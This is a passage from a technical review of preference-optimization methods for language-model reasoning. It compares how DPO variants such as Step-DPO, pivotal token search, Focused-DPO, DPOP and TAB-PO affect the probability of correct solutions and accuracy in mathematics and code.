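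Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) provide the nearest evidence in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They studied GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several solutions to a problem and pushes each one's probability up or down according to whether its reward is above or below the group's average. They sampled eight solutions per problem and kept the problems that had both correct and incorrect solutions. For each of these problems, they restored the original model, made a single update and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct solutions.

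With two small Qwen models on MATH and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME, the correct solutions to some problems barely gained probability, or even lost it. On AIME, the probability fell for a significant share of problems. The gains were often several times as large when the researchers stopped penalizing incorrect solutions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports the same kind of comparison on 40 MATH problems and also finds that incorrect solutions can hold back the learning of correct ones.

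The problems with the smallest gains tended to have incorrect solutions that were nearly right, or that had the right answer in the wrong format. This doesn't necessarily support the claim about edit distance, because a nearly right solution can be worded very differently from the correct one. In one example, the task is to count the odd primes below 30. The correct solution lists nine, and the incorrect one leaves out 29 and counts eight. The reasoning is almost the same, but one solution uses numbered steps and the other continuous prose, so they differ in many tokens.

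Deng and colleagues also tested a score derived in the same way as CHES but with the coefficients for prediction errors left in. They ranked problems by this score and checked how many of the top ones were also among those with the smallest gains:

| Model and problems | Overlap in top 10 | Expected by chance | Overlap in top 15 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, 57 AIME problems | 50% | 17.5% | 75% | 26.3% |
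| Qwen-Math 1.5B, 47 MATH problems | 60% | 21.3% | 75% | 31.9% |

(An overlap of exactly 75% is impossible with 15 problems, so those two figures must be approximate.) The score does much better than chance, which suggests that similarity in hidden states and prediction errors matters in mathematics too. But the researchers compared it only with random ranking, so the result doesn't show whether edit distance would have done as well.

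GRPO also treats shared text differently from DPO. The weights it gives to a group of eight solutions add up to zero, so they cancel on an opening shared by all eight, as DPO's do on a shared prefix. They may not cancel on an opening shared by only some of the solutions. If seven solutions are correct, each has a weight of 0.38, and the incorrect one has a weight of −2.65. If the incorrect solution shares its opening with just one correct solution, the net weight on that opening is −2.27, and GRPO directly lowers the opening's probability.

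*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) examines two of the worst-affected examples from training a model to answer questions with a search engine. In one, the correct and incorrect attempts were almost identical until a small deviation near the end. In the other, the incorrect attempt was longer than the correct one and began with a long passage to which the model assigned low probability. Checking edit distance would have identified the first example as risky but probably missed the second.

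## Accuracy in mathematics and code after training on close pairs

Training can lower the probability of a correct solution without making the model worse at solving problems. Suppose that after "84 − 15 =" training lowers the probability of 69 from 0.55 to 0.45 and that of 71 from 0.40 to 0.01. If the freed probability is spread thinly over many other numbers, 69 is still the most probable token, and a model that always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) still answers 69. If a single number such as 79 ends up with 0.50, the model answers 79, even though the probability of 69 has fallen by the same amount as in the first case.

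Most experiments in mathematics and code report benchmark scores but not the log-probabilities of the chosen solutions, so they can't confirm or rule out likelihood displacement. They do show whether training on a given kind of pair made the model better or worse at its task.

### A collapse without close pairs

The largest reported losses come from *Full-Step-DPO*. Xu and colleagues started from four fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared plain DPO with Step-DPO, which contrasts single steps:

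| Model | GSM8K before (%) | After DPO | After Step-DPO | MATH before (%) | After DPO | After Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7 | 70.7 | 79.6 | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 78.5 | 62.3 | 80.1 | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 86.4 | 87.3 | 86.6 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 88.3 | 27.3 | 88.4 | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 |

(The paper prints the fall of Qwen2-7B on MATH as 23.9 points, but the two scores differ by 33.9.)

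The paper describes this instability as consistent with Pal and colleagues' work, but it is little evidence that near-identical pairs are harmful. The paper reports no edit distances, and nothing suggests that the pairs were near-identical. The researchers sampled 32 solutions per problem and scored every step with a process reward model, which estimates whether a reasoning step is sound. They then combined the four correct solutions with the highest average scores and the four incorrect ones with the lowest, which gave 16 pairs per problem. They built these pairs for their own method, and the DPO baseline presumably used the same ones. Independent samples from one model may share an opening, but picking the best and the worst probably makes the two solutions in a pair less alike.

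The losses on easy problems are also odd. AddSub is a set of 395 word problems that need only addition and subtraction. Plain DPO cut MetaMath-Mistral-7B's score on it from 86.6% to 53.4%, a much larger drop than the 7 points on GSM8K. Llama-3-8B fell from 88.4% to 60.0%. If the models had only become worse at long chains of reasoning, they should have lost least on these problems. They may have started to write their answers in a broken or unusual way, but this is a guess because the paper doesn't show any of their answers.

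Lu and colleagues happened to run plain DPO on one of the same models, also with independently sampled pairs, and got the opposite result. The starting scores are identical, which makes the two runs unusually easy to compare (assuming that the DPO baseline in *Full-Step-DPO* used the settings the paper lists for preference training in general):

| MetaMath-Mistral-7B with plain DPO | Xu and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
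|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (%) | 77.7 → 70.7 | 77.7 → 81.0 |
| MATH (%) | 28.2 → 24.8 | 28.2 → 28.7 |
| β | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pairs per problem | up to 16 | about 1 |
| Selection | best correct with worst incorrect | no ranking by quality |

The second run took about 400 updates. The first could have taken up to 2,500 if all of the roughly 10,000 problems produced 16 pairs each. Any of these differences could explain the result, and similarity between the solutions is not an obvious explanation.

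Qwen2-7B's accuracy doesn't always collapse either. In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) applied plain DPO to the same fine-tuned model, and its accuracy on MATH rose from 54.8% to 55.0%. The 72-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 62.5%.

More recent results are also mixed. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, used DPO on 70,352 preference pairs as a baseline. DPO raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 68.9 to 70.3. But a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DPO and then reinforcement learning scored 50.5, compared with 54.2 when the DPO stage was omitted. The experiment did not vary how close the pairs were, but it suggests that developers should also check the model after any later training stage.

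### Stopping after one step

Step-DPO trains on pairs of solutions that share a correct opening and end soon after they diverge. To build about 10,000 pairs, Lai and colleagues first had the model solve problems with known answers and kept the solutions whose final answers were wrong. GPT-4 or a person then marked the first incorrect step in each solution, and this became the rejected step. Finally, the model wrote several new continuations from the steps before the error. When a continuation reached the right answer, its first step could serve as the chosen step after a further check for errors.

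The chosen and rejected steps are therefore separate attempts by the same model to continue the same text. They may differ in one number or in almost every word, and the paper doesn't report which is more common. The shared opening has no effect on the DPO gradient, but stopping training at the end of the step matters because a pair like "69." and "71." then has almost no shared tokens after the difference that could lose probability.

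Step-DPO produced modest gains. With β at 0.4 and 10,000 pairs, Qwen2-7B rose from 54.8% to 55.8% on MATH. The fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter model, with β at 0.5, gained 3 points. In a direct comparison using 5,000 training examples, Step-DPO scored 55.8% and plain DPO 55.0% with the small model, while with the large one they scored 64.1% and 62.5%. These differences amount to 40 and 80 problems on the 5,000-problem test. When Xu and colleagues tested Step-DPO, most of its gains were around 1 point or less, and Llama-3-8B lost 0.8 points on MATH.

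Lu and colleagues' method, Step-Controlled DPO, also branches off from a correct solution, but it keeps the whole wrong continuation, which may run for many steps. Lu and colleagues mixed these pairs with ordinary ones. To check that any gain didn't simply come from having more data, they also trained a DPO baseline on about the same number of ordinary pairs:

| Model | Benchmark | Before (%) | DPO, equal data | Step-Controlled DPO |
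|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, own fine-tuning | GSM8K | 76.8 | 79.0 | 80.1 |
| | MATH | 43.2 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 77.7 | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| | MATH | 28.2 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 78.1 | 78.3 | 80.4 |
| | MATH | 39.3 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | GSM8K | 86.4 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| | MATH | 55.8 | 57.5 | 58.1 |

Step-Controlled DPO scored higher in all eight comparisons. Some of the differences are tiny (0.3 points on GSM8K is four problems), but the consistency is encouraging. Leaving the copied steps out of the loss changes nothing, so the gains must come from the new continuations. These start from the same point as the correct ones, which gives the model a more direct comparison of possible next steps.

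These results also show that long text after the divergence isn't harmful in itself. However, the two continuations were written separately, so they probably share few long stretches of text. Pal and colleagues' argument is about such stretches, so Step-Controlled DPO hardly tests it.

*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a general shift from comparing full solutions to comparing steps and credits it with more faithful reasoning. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), many developers now use tree search to find their pairs, choosing steps with high and low estimated value. That survey also covers CausalFlow, which changes a suspect step in an agent's work to check that the step caused the failure, then pairs the wrong step with the corrected one.

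### Pairs of single tokens

Pivotal token search, which Microsoft used in training the language model phi-4, shortens the pair to one chosen token and one rejected token. The method uses the probability that the model will reach a correct answer from a given point in its solution. To estimate this probability, a developer has the model finish the solution from that point many times and uses a checker to count the correct results.

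Suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time after "7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 15 =", 98% of the time after writing 69 next, and 2% of the time after writing 71 instead. The number is a pivotal token because it sharply changes the chance of success. To find such tokens without testing every position, the search takes a complete solution and compares the success rate before and after it. If the rates differ by more than a threshold, the search splits the text into two segments and repeats the comparison on each, until a segment shows little change or contains only one token. The search can miss pivotal tokens when a helpful one and a harmful one fall in the same segment and cancel out.

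Each pivotal token found becomes a training pair. The prompt is the problem plus the solution up to that token, the chosen answer is a token that raises the success rate, and the rejected answer is one that lowers it. The developers used only problems that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, because very easy and very hard problems contain few pivotal tokens.

The developers give two arguments against full-length pairs. First, a correct solution can contain a token that made success less likely, and DPO rewards that token along with the rest. In their example, such a token had a probability of only 0.12. Since the gradient on a token grows as its probability shrinks, DPO would raise this harmful token's probability especially strongly. Second, once two texts diverge, the model predicts each token in a different context, so comparing the token probabilities means little. They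 argue that the signal should come from the first tokens after the split.

Normalized edit distance is misleading for these pairs. The two answers differ by a single substitution, but because their length is one, the normalized distance is 1.0, the largest possible value. No tokens follow the substitution, so the mechanism that Pal and colleagues described can't operate.

Microsoft's training had two rounds of DPO. The second used about 850,000 pairs of full-length answers from several models, with GPT-4o as the judge. An ablation (a comparison that leaves out one part of the training) shows what each round contributed:

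| Benchmark | Before DPO | Pivotal tokens only | Full-length pairs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| MGSM (word problems in several languages) | 80.8 | 80.8 | 81.5 | 80.6 |

Training on single-token pairs raised the model's MATH score by 3.4 points, while training on full-length pairs raised it by 0.5. The two training rounds also differed in their prompts, sources of answers and method of choosing the preferred answer, so pair length may not explain the gap. Training on about 250,000 examples, nearly all of them single-token pairs, did not reduce the model's accuracy in mathematics.

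A token can be pivotal without being an error. In one pair, both tokens start a valid way of clearing the denominators from an equation, but the model succeeds more often when it cross-multiplies directly. Neither edit distance nor checking each step for correctness can detect this difference in success rate.

### Programs with the same beginning and end

The pairs that most resemble those in Pal and colleagues' argument come from programming. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focused-DPO*, had a model write ten programs for each task, along with tests, and sorted the programs into correct and incorrect ones. They then chose pairs in which the two programs differed strongly in quality but had long stretches of identical code at the beginning and end. For Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, the average lengths in tokens were:

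| Part | Correct program | Incorrect program |
|---|---|---|
| Common prefix | 78 | 78 |
| Differing middle | 57 | 43 |
| Common suffix | 34 | 34 |

Replacing one middle with the other takes at most about 57 edits, so the normalized edit distance is typically no more than about a third. That limit is well above the 0.12 of the running example, but the two answers in a pair are still much closer to each other than most independently written answers are, and they share an identical passage after the difference.

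To check that the middle determines whether a program works, the researchers counted how often each part appeared in correct and incorrect programs:

| Text | In correct programs (%) | In incorrect programs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Common prefix | 79.1 | 73.3 |
| Common suffix | 84.8 | 78.6 |
| Prefix with the chosen middle | 63.7 | 9.1 |
| Prefix with the rejected middle | 1.2 | 55.8 |

Part of this contrast comes from the selection itself, which favored middles that separate good programs from bad ones. In a second, more convincing check, 90% of the model's programs passed when it continued from the prefix and the chosen middle, compared with 3% when it continued from the prefix and the rejected middle.

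Zhang and colleagues also report that the model had almost no preference between the two middles before training. They measured preference by subtracting one probability from the other, which is misleading for long passages. If each of 57 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.002, so the difference is close to zero even when one middle is many times as probable as the other. A difference in log-probabilities would have shown such a preference.

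Training on these pairs with plain DPO improved accuracy slightly on most benchmarks. Across five models and four benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and stricter versions of both with more tests), it raised 18 of the 20 scores and left two unchanged. For Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, the score on the stricter version of MBPP rose from 71.4% to 74.3%, a gain of 11 problems out of 378. But on LiveCodeBench, a harder set of competition problems, the same model's score fell from 31.2% to 31.0% overall and from 3.4% to 1.9% on the hardest problems (from about nine solved problems to five).

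These results are the best available evidence that plain DPO can help even when the two texts are close and share a long ending. They don't show that the shared ending kept its probability. The researchers selected the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from ten passes through the data, which may have avoided damage present in later checkpoints.

### Fewer irrelevant differences

DPO does not distinguish the differences between two answers that matter from those that don't. If the correct solution is also longer, friendlier or full of headings, training will favor those features too. This is the main argument for making pairs as similar as possible. For this reason, contrastive revision, also known as CLAIR, produces the chosen answer by minimally revising the rejected one, so that nearly every difference between them should matter.

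*DCRM* turns this idea into a score for any pair, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

DCRM = [σ(r) − 0.5] / (e + p + 1)

Here r is the difference between a reward model's scores for the two answers, e is their edit distance in tokens, and p is the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair scores high only if its answers differ clearly in quality and little in other ways. Distance lowers the score, but closeness alone isn't enough for a high one, as it would be if pairs were ranked only by edit distance.

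The experiments used chat data and small models. Training sets with a higher average DCRM tended to give larger gains on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval (correlation 0.59). So did sets with a smaller edit distance between paired answers (correlation −0.51 between edit distance and gain). The worst sets took every chosen answer from a stronger model and every rejected answer from a weaker one. Training on them lowered LLaMA-3.2-1B's AlpacaEval score from 14.2% to 10.3%, and the trained models learned differences in style between the two sources, such as the use of emojis.

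Choosing the pair with the highest DCRM from an existing pool of answers usually improved results. LLaMA-3.2-1B, trained on its own answers, scored 24.8% on AlpacaEval with pairs chosen this way and 22.8% with pairs chosen for their reward difference alone.

LLaMA-2-7B-Chat scored 12.6% before training and 22.4% after training on pairs chosen by the full formula, which considers both closeness and reward difference. In an ablation, the researchers removed the reward difference so that the formula picked the closest answers, and the model reached only 14.8%. Very similar answers are often about equally good, so the model had little to learn from these pairs.

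Applying these results directly to worked solutions would be risky. Even after selection, the chat answers differed by an average of 339 to 458 tokens, depending on the dataset, whereas the running example has an edit distance of 2. If the reference model gives 69 a probability of 0.5 and 71 a probability of 0.2, and the rest of each solution is equally probable, the denominator in the formula is 3.9. For an average pair of LLaMA-2's own answers, it is about 460. With the same reward difference, the running example would score more than a hundred times as high. The benefit leveled off at high scores well within the range the researchers tested, and their data doesn't cover pairs this close.

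### What could separate helpful pairs from harmful ones

A small edit distance does not reliably predict lower accuracy. Plain DPO on fairly close pairs improved most programming scores, and the worst collapse in mathematics happened with pairs not selected for closeness. Several other factors could explain both results, but researchers have tested only some of them directly.

No one has varied the length of the shared suffix while keeping the error the same, but Focused-DPO includes a partial test. Its method leaves the suffix out of the rejected program's log-ratio. When Zhang and colleagues put it back, the model solved two fewer problems on the stricter version of HumanEval, two fewer on MBPP and five fewer on the stricter version of MBPP, with no change on the original HumanEval. This fits Pal and colleagues' argument, but the effect is small, and the model still scored better than before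 training. The comparison also doesn't isolate the harm from lowering the suffix's probability in the rejected program, because counting the suffix only in the correct program directly raises its probability there.

Ending the pair soon after the divergence plausibly helps for the same reason. Step-DPO and pivotal token search both do this, and both did better than full-length pairs in mathematics, but in each case the shorter pairs were also produced differently. A controlled test would cut one set of full solutions at different distances after the error and train a separate model on each version.

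Putting more weight on the differing tokens can lower accuracy. Focused-DPO normally gives the middle of each solution, where the two versions differ, twice as much weight as the suffix. Raising that factor to five cut the score on the stricter version of HumanEval to 76.8%, below the 84.1% the model scored before this training.

The constant β may affect accuracy more than any property of the pairs, but the evidence comes from comparing different papers. MetaMath-Mistral-7B lost accuracy with β at 0.05 and gained accuracy with β at 0.5, though the learning rate and the choice of pairs also differed. A low β does not always reduce accuracy, since two of Lu and colleagues' models improved with β at 0.1 and a low learning rate.

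*GPO* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect β to have a strong effect on pairs that share an opening and differ in the next step. Its theorem assumes that the reference model writes both steps and that the better step is the one with the higher advantage, which is how much a step improves the expected result over the model's average next step. The optimal DPO model is then the one that would result from imitating the reference model's steps, each weighted by exp(advantage / β). For a step that raises the chance of success by 0.2, the weight is 1.6 when β is 0.4 and 55 when β is 0.05. A small β therefore makes training much more sensitive to modest differences in quality, including misjudged ones. The theorem describes the end point of ideal training, not what happens to individual tokens along the way. In the paper's experiments, its version of DPO beat plain DPO on all seven reported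 scores, by 1.1 to 6.7 points.

Lai and colleagues directly tested whether it matters who wrote the chosen text. They trained Qwen2-7B once on correct steps that the model had written itself and once on steps that GPT-4 had corrected. Its score on MATH rose from 54.8% to 55.8% with its own steps and to 55.1% with GPT-4's. They attribute the gap to the low probability that the model assigns to GPT-4's text, which makes it hard to learn. But a correction probably keeps more of the original wording than a new attempt does, so the two steps in each GPT-4 pair may also have been more alike. The chat experiments in *DCRM* are also inconclusive. LLaMA-2 learned best from its own answers, while LLaMA-3.2 did slightly better on AlpacaEval with pairs written by Gemma-2-9B.

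The remaining explanation is how reliably the differing token determines whether a solution is correct. Pivotal token search measures this for every pair, and the 90% and 3% pass rates in Focused-DPO show that its differing middle sections usually do determine correctness. The weak result from the closest chat pairs suggests that closeness helps little when the differing token doesn't matter. But Lu and colleagues cut their solutions at random steps, so the first differing token must often have been a harmless change of wording, and their models still improved.

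Planted errors are certain to be errors, but lowering their probability can hardly improve the model's arithmetic if the model would almost never make them. No experiment has compared planted errors with the model's own errors at the same edit distance.

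## Remedies: which zone each one protects

Plain DPO gives the shared prefix no direct push, can move probability from both numbers to a third at the point of divergence, and can make shared tokens in the tail less probable. Most remedies change how strongly training pushes the correct solution up relative to how strongly it pushes the incorrect one down. If k is the ratio of these two strengths, each update moves the model in the direction

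k × ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)

In plain DPO, k is 1. Yuan and colleagues use the same ratio to compare preference losses.

The two gradients are identical in the shared prefix, so a net push of k − 1 remains, and any k above 1 directly raises the prefix's probability. In the tail, the word "The" from the earlier example has a probability of 0.90 after the correct text and 0.60 after the incorrect text. The squared length of its gradient in the correct solution is 0.015, and the inner product with its gradient in the incorrect solution is 0.06. If both contexts share the update, a step changes the word's log-probability in the correct solution by 0.015k − 0.06, so the fall stops at k = 4. In this example the two gradients point in the same direction and the one from the incorrect solution is four times as long, so at k = 4 they cancel and training doesn't change the word's probability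 in either solution.

### DPO-Positive

DPOP subtracts a penalty from the margin when the correct solution has become less probable than it was under the reference model. As *Rethinking DPO* restates it, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [margin − λ × max(0, −log-ratio of the chosen solution)])

While the chosen solution's log-ratio is zero or higher, the penalty is zero and DPOP is the same as DPO. Once the log-ratio is negative, the expression in square brackets becomes (1 + λ) × the chosen log-ratio − the rejected log-ratio. The gradient is then

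−β σ(−β × penalized margin) × [(1 + λ) ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

so k is 1 + λ, and the fall in the tail example stops at λ = 3. (The value of λ depends on how a paper writes the loss. Yuan and colleagues put λ outside β, which makes k equal to 1 + λ/β. With β at 0.1, their λ would have to be 0.3 for the same effect.)

The penalty separates two training runs to which plain DPO gives the same loss. In the earlier example, one run ended with log-ratios of +1 and −7 and the other with −2 and −10, so both had a margin of 8 and a loss of 0.37. With λ at 3, the first run's loss stays at 0.37, but the second run's penalized margin is 2 and its loss is 0.60. The second run's gradient weight also rises from 0.31β to 0.45β, which further strengthens the update.

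Where the two solutions diverge, DPOP can push down numbers outside the pair, which plain DPO does not. In the earlier example, 69 has probability 0.5, 71 has 0.2 and all other tokens together have 0.3. Plain DPO pushes their logits by +1, −1 and 0, respectively. With λ at 3 and the penalty active, DPOP pushes them by +2.5, −1.6 and −0.9. This works against a shift of probability to 79, but the penalty becomes active only after the correct solution as a whole has lost probability.

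The penalty depends on the log-ratio of the whole solution, so a gain on one token can offset a loss on another. If training raises 69 from 0.5 to 0.9, the correct solution gains 0.59 in log-probability. The 84 in the shared prefix could then fall from 0.6 to 0.33 before the penalty took effect. Individual tokens can also keep losing probability while the penalty is active. Take the earlier pair in which 69 and 71 start at 0.5 and 0.4 and 21 shared tokens follow, each like "The". With λ at 1, a step raises the log-probability of 69 by 1.32 and lowers that of each shared token by 0.03, so the solution still gains 0.69 overall.

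DPOP sets a soft floor near the reference probability and adds no upward push above it. If plain DPO would lower a correct solution's probability, the probability falls below the reference level, a large enough λ pushes it back above, and then it falls again. With many training pairs the outcome can be better, because a push on one correct solution may also raise the probability of others. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment with summaries, the log-probability of the chosen answers rose steadily under DPOP instead of falling.

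*Rethinking DPO* objects that the penalty becomes large only when the correct solution's probability is close to zero, and that the loss can still reach its minimum through the incorrect solution alone. The penalty does grow slowly, but the factor 1 + λ applies in full as soon as the correct solution's log-ratio turns negative. The second objection is more serious. Suppose the correct solution has a log-ratio of −2 and the incorrect one has fallen to −50. With λ = 3 and β = 0.1, the penalized margin is 42 and the gradient weight is only 0.015β. The correct solution is 7.4 times less probable than it was at the start, and training now does almost nothing to restore it.

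Pal and colleagues introduced DPOP and compared it with DPO on benchmarks that included mathematics. Fodeh and colleagues later trained six models with each loss to produce structured records. On the top-level labels in clinical messages, DPOP scored higher than DPO with every model, but by only 0.05 to 0.23 points of F1 for five models and 1.48 for the sixth. On relations between scientific terms, the difference ranged from −1.7 to +2.4 points. The paper tracks the margin during training but not the log-probability of the chosen records, so it doesn't show whether the penalty was active. The penalty may seldom have been active, which would make DPOP nearly the same as DPO and explain the small differences.

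### A likelihood term on the correct solution

A simpler remedy adds ordinary imitation of the correct solution:

loss = DPO loss − α × log π(chosen)

Pang and colleagues (2024) applied this combination to reasoning in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, and two other groups proposed it the same year. The combination increases the strength of the upward push on the correct solution to β σ(−β × margin) + α and leaves the downward push on the incorrect one unchanged.

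Unlike the DPOP penalty, this term is active from the first step and doesn't depend on the reference model. It is also outside the logistic function, so its push doesn't shrink as the margin grows. With β at 0.1 and α at 1, k rises from 21 at the start to 101 when the margin reaches 22 nats. The push on a token shrinks only as the model's probability for that token approaches 1.

The likelihood term therefore provides the training signal that DPO lacks in the shared prefix. If the model gives 84 a probability of 0.6 after "7 × 12 =", the term pushes the logit of 84 up with a gradient of 0.4α, even if both solutions have 84 there. Where the solutions diverge, the term pushes down the logit of every number other than 69. In the tail example, an α of 0.15 is enough to stop the fall at the start of training.

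These figures assume that α multiplies the sum of the log-probabilities. Some training code averages over tokens instead, which makes the term much weaker, so the tail can be protected very differently in two papers that use the same α. With averaging, an α of 1 adds only 0.059 to the push on each token of the 17-token solution, so k starts at 2.2 and "The" still loses probability. For a 200-token solution, k starts at 1.1, which is hardly different from DPO.

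*Rethinking DPO* warns about the opposite problem, an imitation term so strong that it outweighs the preference term. With β at 0.1 and α at 1, the imitation part of the gradient is always at least ten times as large as the preference part. The paper plots the loss for a pair with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. At an α of 0.01 or 0.1, the loss still favours lowering the rejected answer alone. At 1 it behaves as intended, and at 10 it pulls the model far from the reference. The paper also mentions overfitting. For worked solutions that a checker has confirmed, moving away from the reference model towards the correct solution is partly the purpose of training. The more likely harm is a loss of variety, since the term rewards one wording of a derivation that can be written in many ways.

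A larger k also makes it harder to lower the incorrect solution's probability. Yuan and colleagues show that the rejected solution loses probability only if the gradient inner product is less than the rejected solution's squared gradient length divided by k. For "The" after the incorrect text, the squared length is 0.24, so its probability stops falling when k reaches 4 and rises when k is larger. This seems harmless in a close pair because "The" is not the error. At the point of divergence, the inner product is negative, so a larger k lowers the probability of 71 more.

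Yuan and colleagues found that three losses with such a term (CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF) raised the log-probability of chosen summaries, as DPOP did. Razin and colleagues added the term when training models to refuse unsafe requests, and it prevented the drop in refusals that plain DPO caused. Pang and colleagues compared DPO with and without the term on the math benchmark GSM8K and found that the term clearly helped.

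*Rethinking DPO* proposes a third way to limit the influence of the rejected solution. Its method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the trained model's probability for that solution with a mixture:

m × π(rejected) + (1 − m) × π_ref(rejected)

Here m is a constant between 0 and 1. The mixture can't fall below (1 − m) times the incorrect solution's reference probability, however improbable that solution becomes. When m is 0.5, the incorrect solution can add at most 0.69 nats to the margin, and the rest has to come from the correct solution. The paper proves that if the loss on a single pair falls at every step, the correct solution keeps at least (1 − m) times its reference probability. The downward push on the incorrect solution starts at m times its strength in DPO and weakens as that solution becomes less probable, so the prefix gets a net upward push throughout.

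All these changes have the same kind of effect on the tail example, and their settings can be compared directly:

| Change to DPO | Value of k | Setting that stops the fall of "The" |
|---|---|---|
| DPOP, once the correct solution is below its reference probability | 1 + λ | λ = 3 |
| Likelihood term, summed over tokens | 1 + α / (weight in the DPO gradient) | α = 0.15 at the start, with β at 0.1 |
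| Bounded-DPO | 1/m at the start, then rising | m = 0.25 at the start |
| The same weight w on every rejected token | 1/w | w = 0.25 |

No single value of k suits every token. If the model gives a shared token a probability of 0.99 after the correct text and 0.50 after the incorrect text, k would have to be 50 to keep the token's probability from falling. That probability falls so little per step that preventing it is hardly worthwhile, which is one reason to treat tokens individually.

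Yuan and colleagues suggest choosing k separately for each pair by dividing the norm of the rejected solution's gradient by that of the chosen one's. To a first approximation, this guarantees that the correct solution does not lose probability and the incorrect one does not gain any. This ratio is exactly 4 for "The" alone and 2.8 for the tail of 21 such tokens together with the divergence. The proposal has no benchmark result, and a trainer would have to compute the two gradients separately for every pair.

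### A barrier for uncertain tokens

TAB-PO, the method of Fodeh and colleagues, applies a likelihood term only to tokens of the correct output that the model is unsure of:

loss = DPO loss + c × average of −log π(token) over correct tokens with a probability below τ

In the main experiments, the threshold τ is 0.87 and c is 0.5. In the running example, an 84 with a probability of 0.6 qualifies even though it is in the shared prefix, and so does a 69 at 0.5. "The" does not qualify at 0.90, and DPO can push it down to 0.87 before the barrier acts. Each token therefore has its own floor, whereas DPOP has one floor for the whole solution.

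The barrier may be too weak to hold that floor at first. Its strength is averaged over the tokens below the threshold, so if there are ten, each gets a push of only 0.05. With β at 0.5, the weight in the DPO gradient starts at 0.25, and k for those tokens is only 1.2. The barrier becomes relatively stronger later, when the DPO weight has shrunk and fewer tokens are below the threshold.

The measured gains are large. The table gives changes in F1 compared with supervised fine-tuning, averaged over three runs:

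| Model | Clinical labels: DPO | DPOP | TAB-PO | Scientific relations: DPO | DPOP | TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.3 | +0.3 | +3.9 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +6.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.3 | −0.2 | +5.4 | +0.9 | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.3 | −0.1 | +1.3 | +1.2 | −0.5 | +5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −5.1 | −3.6 | +5.4 | +2.7 | +4.4 | +15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.7 | −1.6 | +4.5 | −0.2 | +2.2 | +8.3 |
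| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.4 | +3.4 | +6.6 | −1.3 | +0.7 | +4.0 |

The experiments don't include DPO with a likelihood term on all tokens, so they can't show that the benefit comes from singling out uncertain tokens. One ablation is also hard to reconcile with that explanation. With τ lowered to 0.25, the score for clinical labels fell to 61.6, far below the 74.8 that plain DPO reached with what appears to be the same model (the reference scores are identical). The result should have been close to plain DPO, because the barrier should rarely act at that threshold. Perhaps the few tokens below 0.25 include doubtful annotations, and averaging over so few tokens gives each one a large weight. With τ at 0.50 or 0.95, the score was within 2 points of the 80.5 in the main setting.

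All of this is information extraction, where a record has one right label and a fixed format. A correct derivation, however, often contains tokens with a probability below 0.87 because the next step could begin in several ways. TAB-PO would push the model towards the training data's wording at each of these tokens, as a general likelihood term does.

### Weaker penalties for shared content

Other methods leave the correct solution's push alone and weaken the penalty on parts of the incorrect one. If a token in the shared prefix has weight 1 in the correct solution and weight w in the incorrect one, the two gradients no longer cancel, and a net upward push of 1 − w remains. Applying the same w to every rejected token gives

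∇ log π(chosen) − w ∇ log π(rejected) = w × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)] + (1 − w) × ∇ log π(chosen)

The first term on the right-hand side is a weaker DPO update, and the second is a likelihood term. So a method that seems only to remove unfair penalties also trains the model to imitate the correct solution. The prefix affects the loss again, because making it more probable now widens the weighted margin.

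GAW-PO, by Dutulescu and colleagues, chooses w separately for each rejected token. It computes the token's gradient and takes the inner product with two references, the gradient of the paired correct solution and the average gradient of all chosen answers in the dataset. The larger of the two products becomes the token's score s. A high score means that penalizing the token would work against the preferred answers. The weight is

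w = σ(−s / largest absolute score in that rejected solution)

When building the reference gradients, the method scales up the contribution of tokens that the model already predicts confidently, so that a few surprising tokens don't dominate. It measures all gradients in a small adapter attached to the model and computes the weights once, before training. This took 63 GPU-hours for about 209,000 pairs, compared with 40 GPU-hours for one training run.

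Dividing by the largest score keeps the input to σ between −1 and 1, so every weight is between 0.27 and 0.73. A shared prefix therefore always gets a net upward push of at least 0.27 times its gradient. At the divergence, 71 should get one of the higher weights, but its penalty is still at least 27% weaker than in DPO. In the tail example, a weight of 0.25 would stop the fall of "The". The lowest possible weight is slightly higher, so "The" still falls, but at that weight it falls by only about 0.001 per step instead of 0.045.

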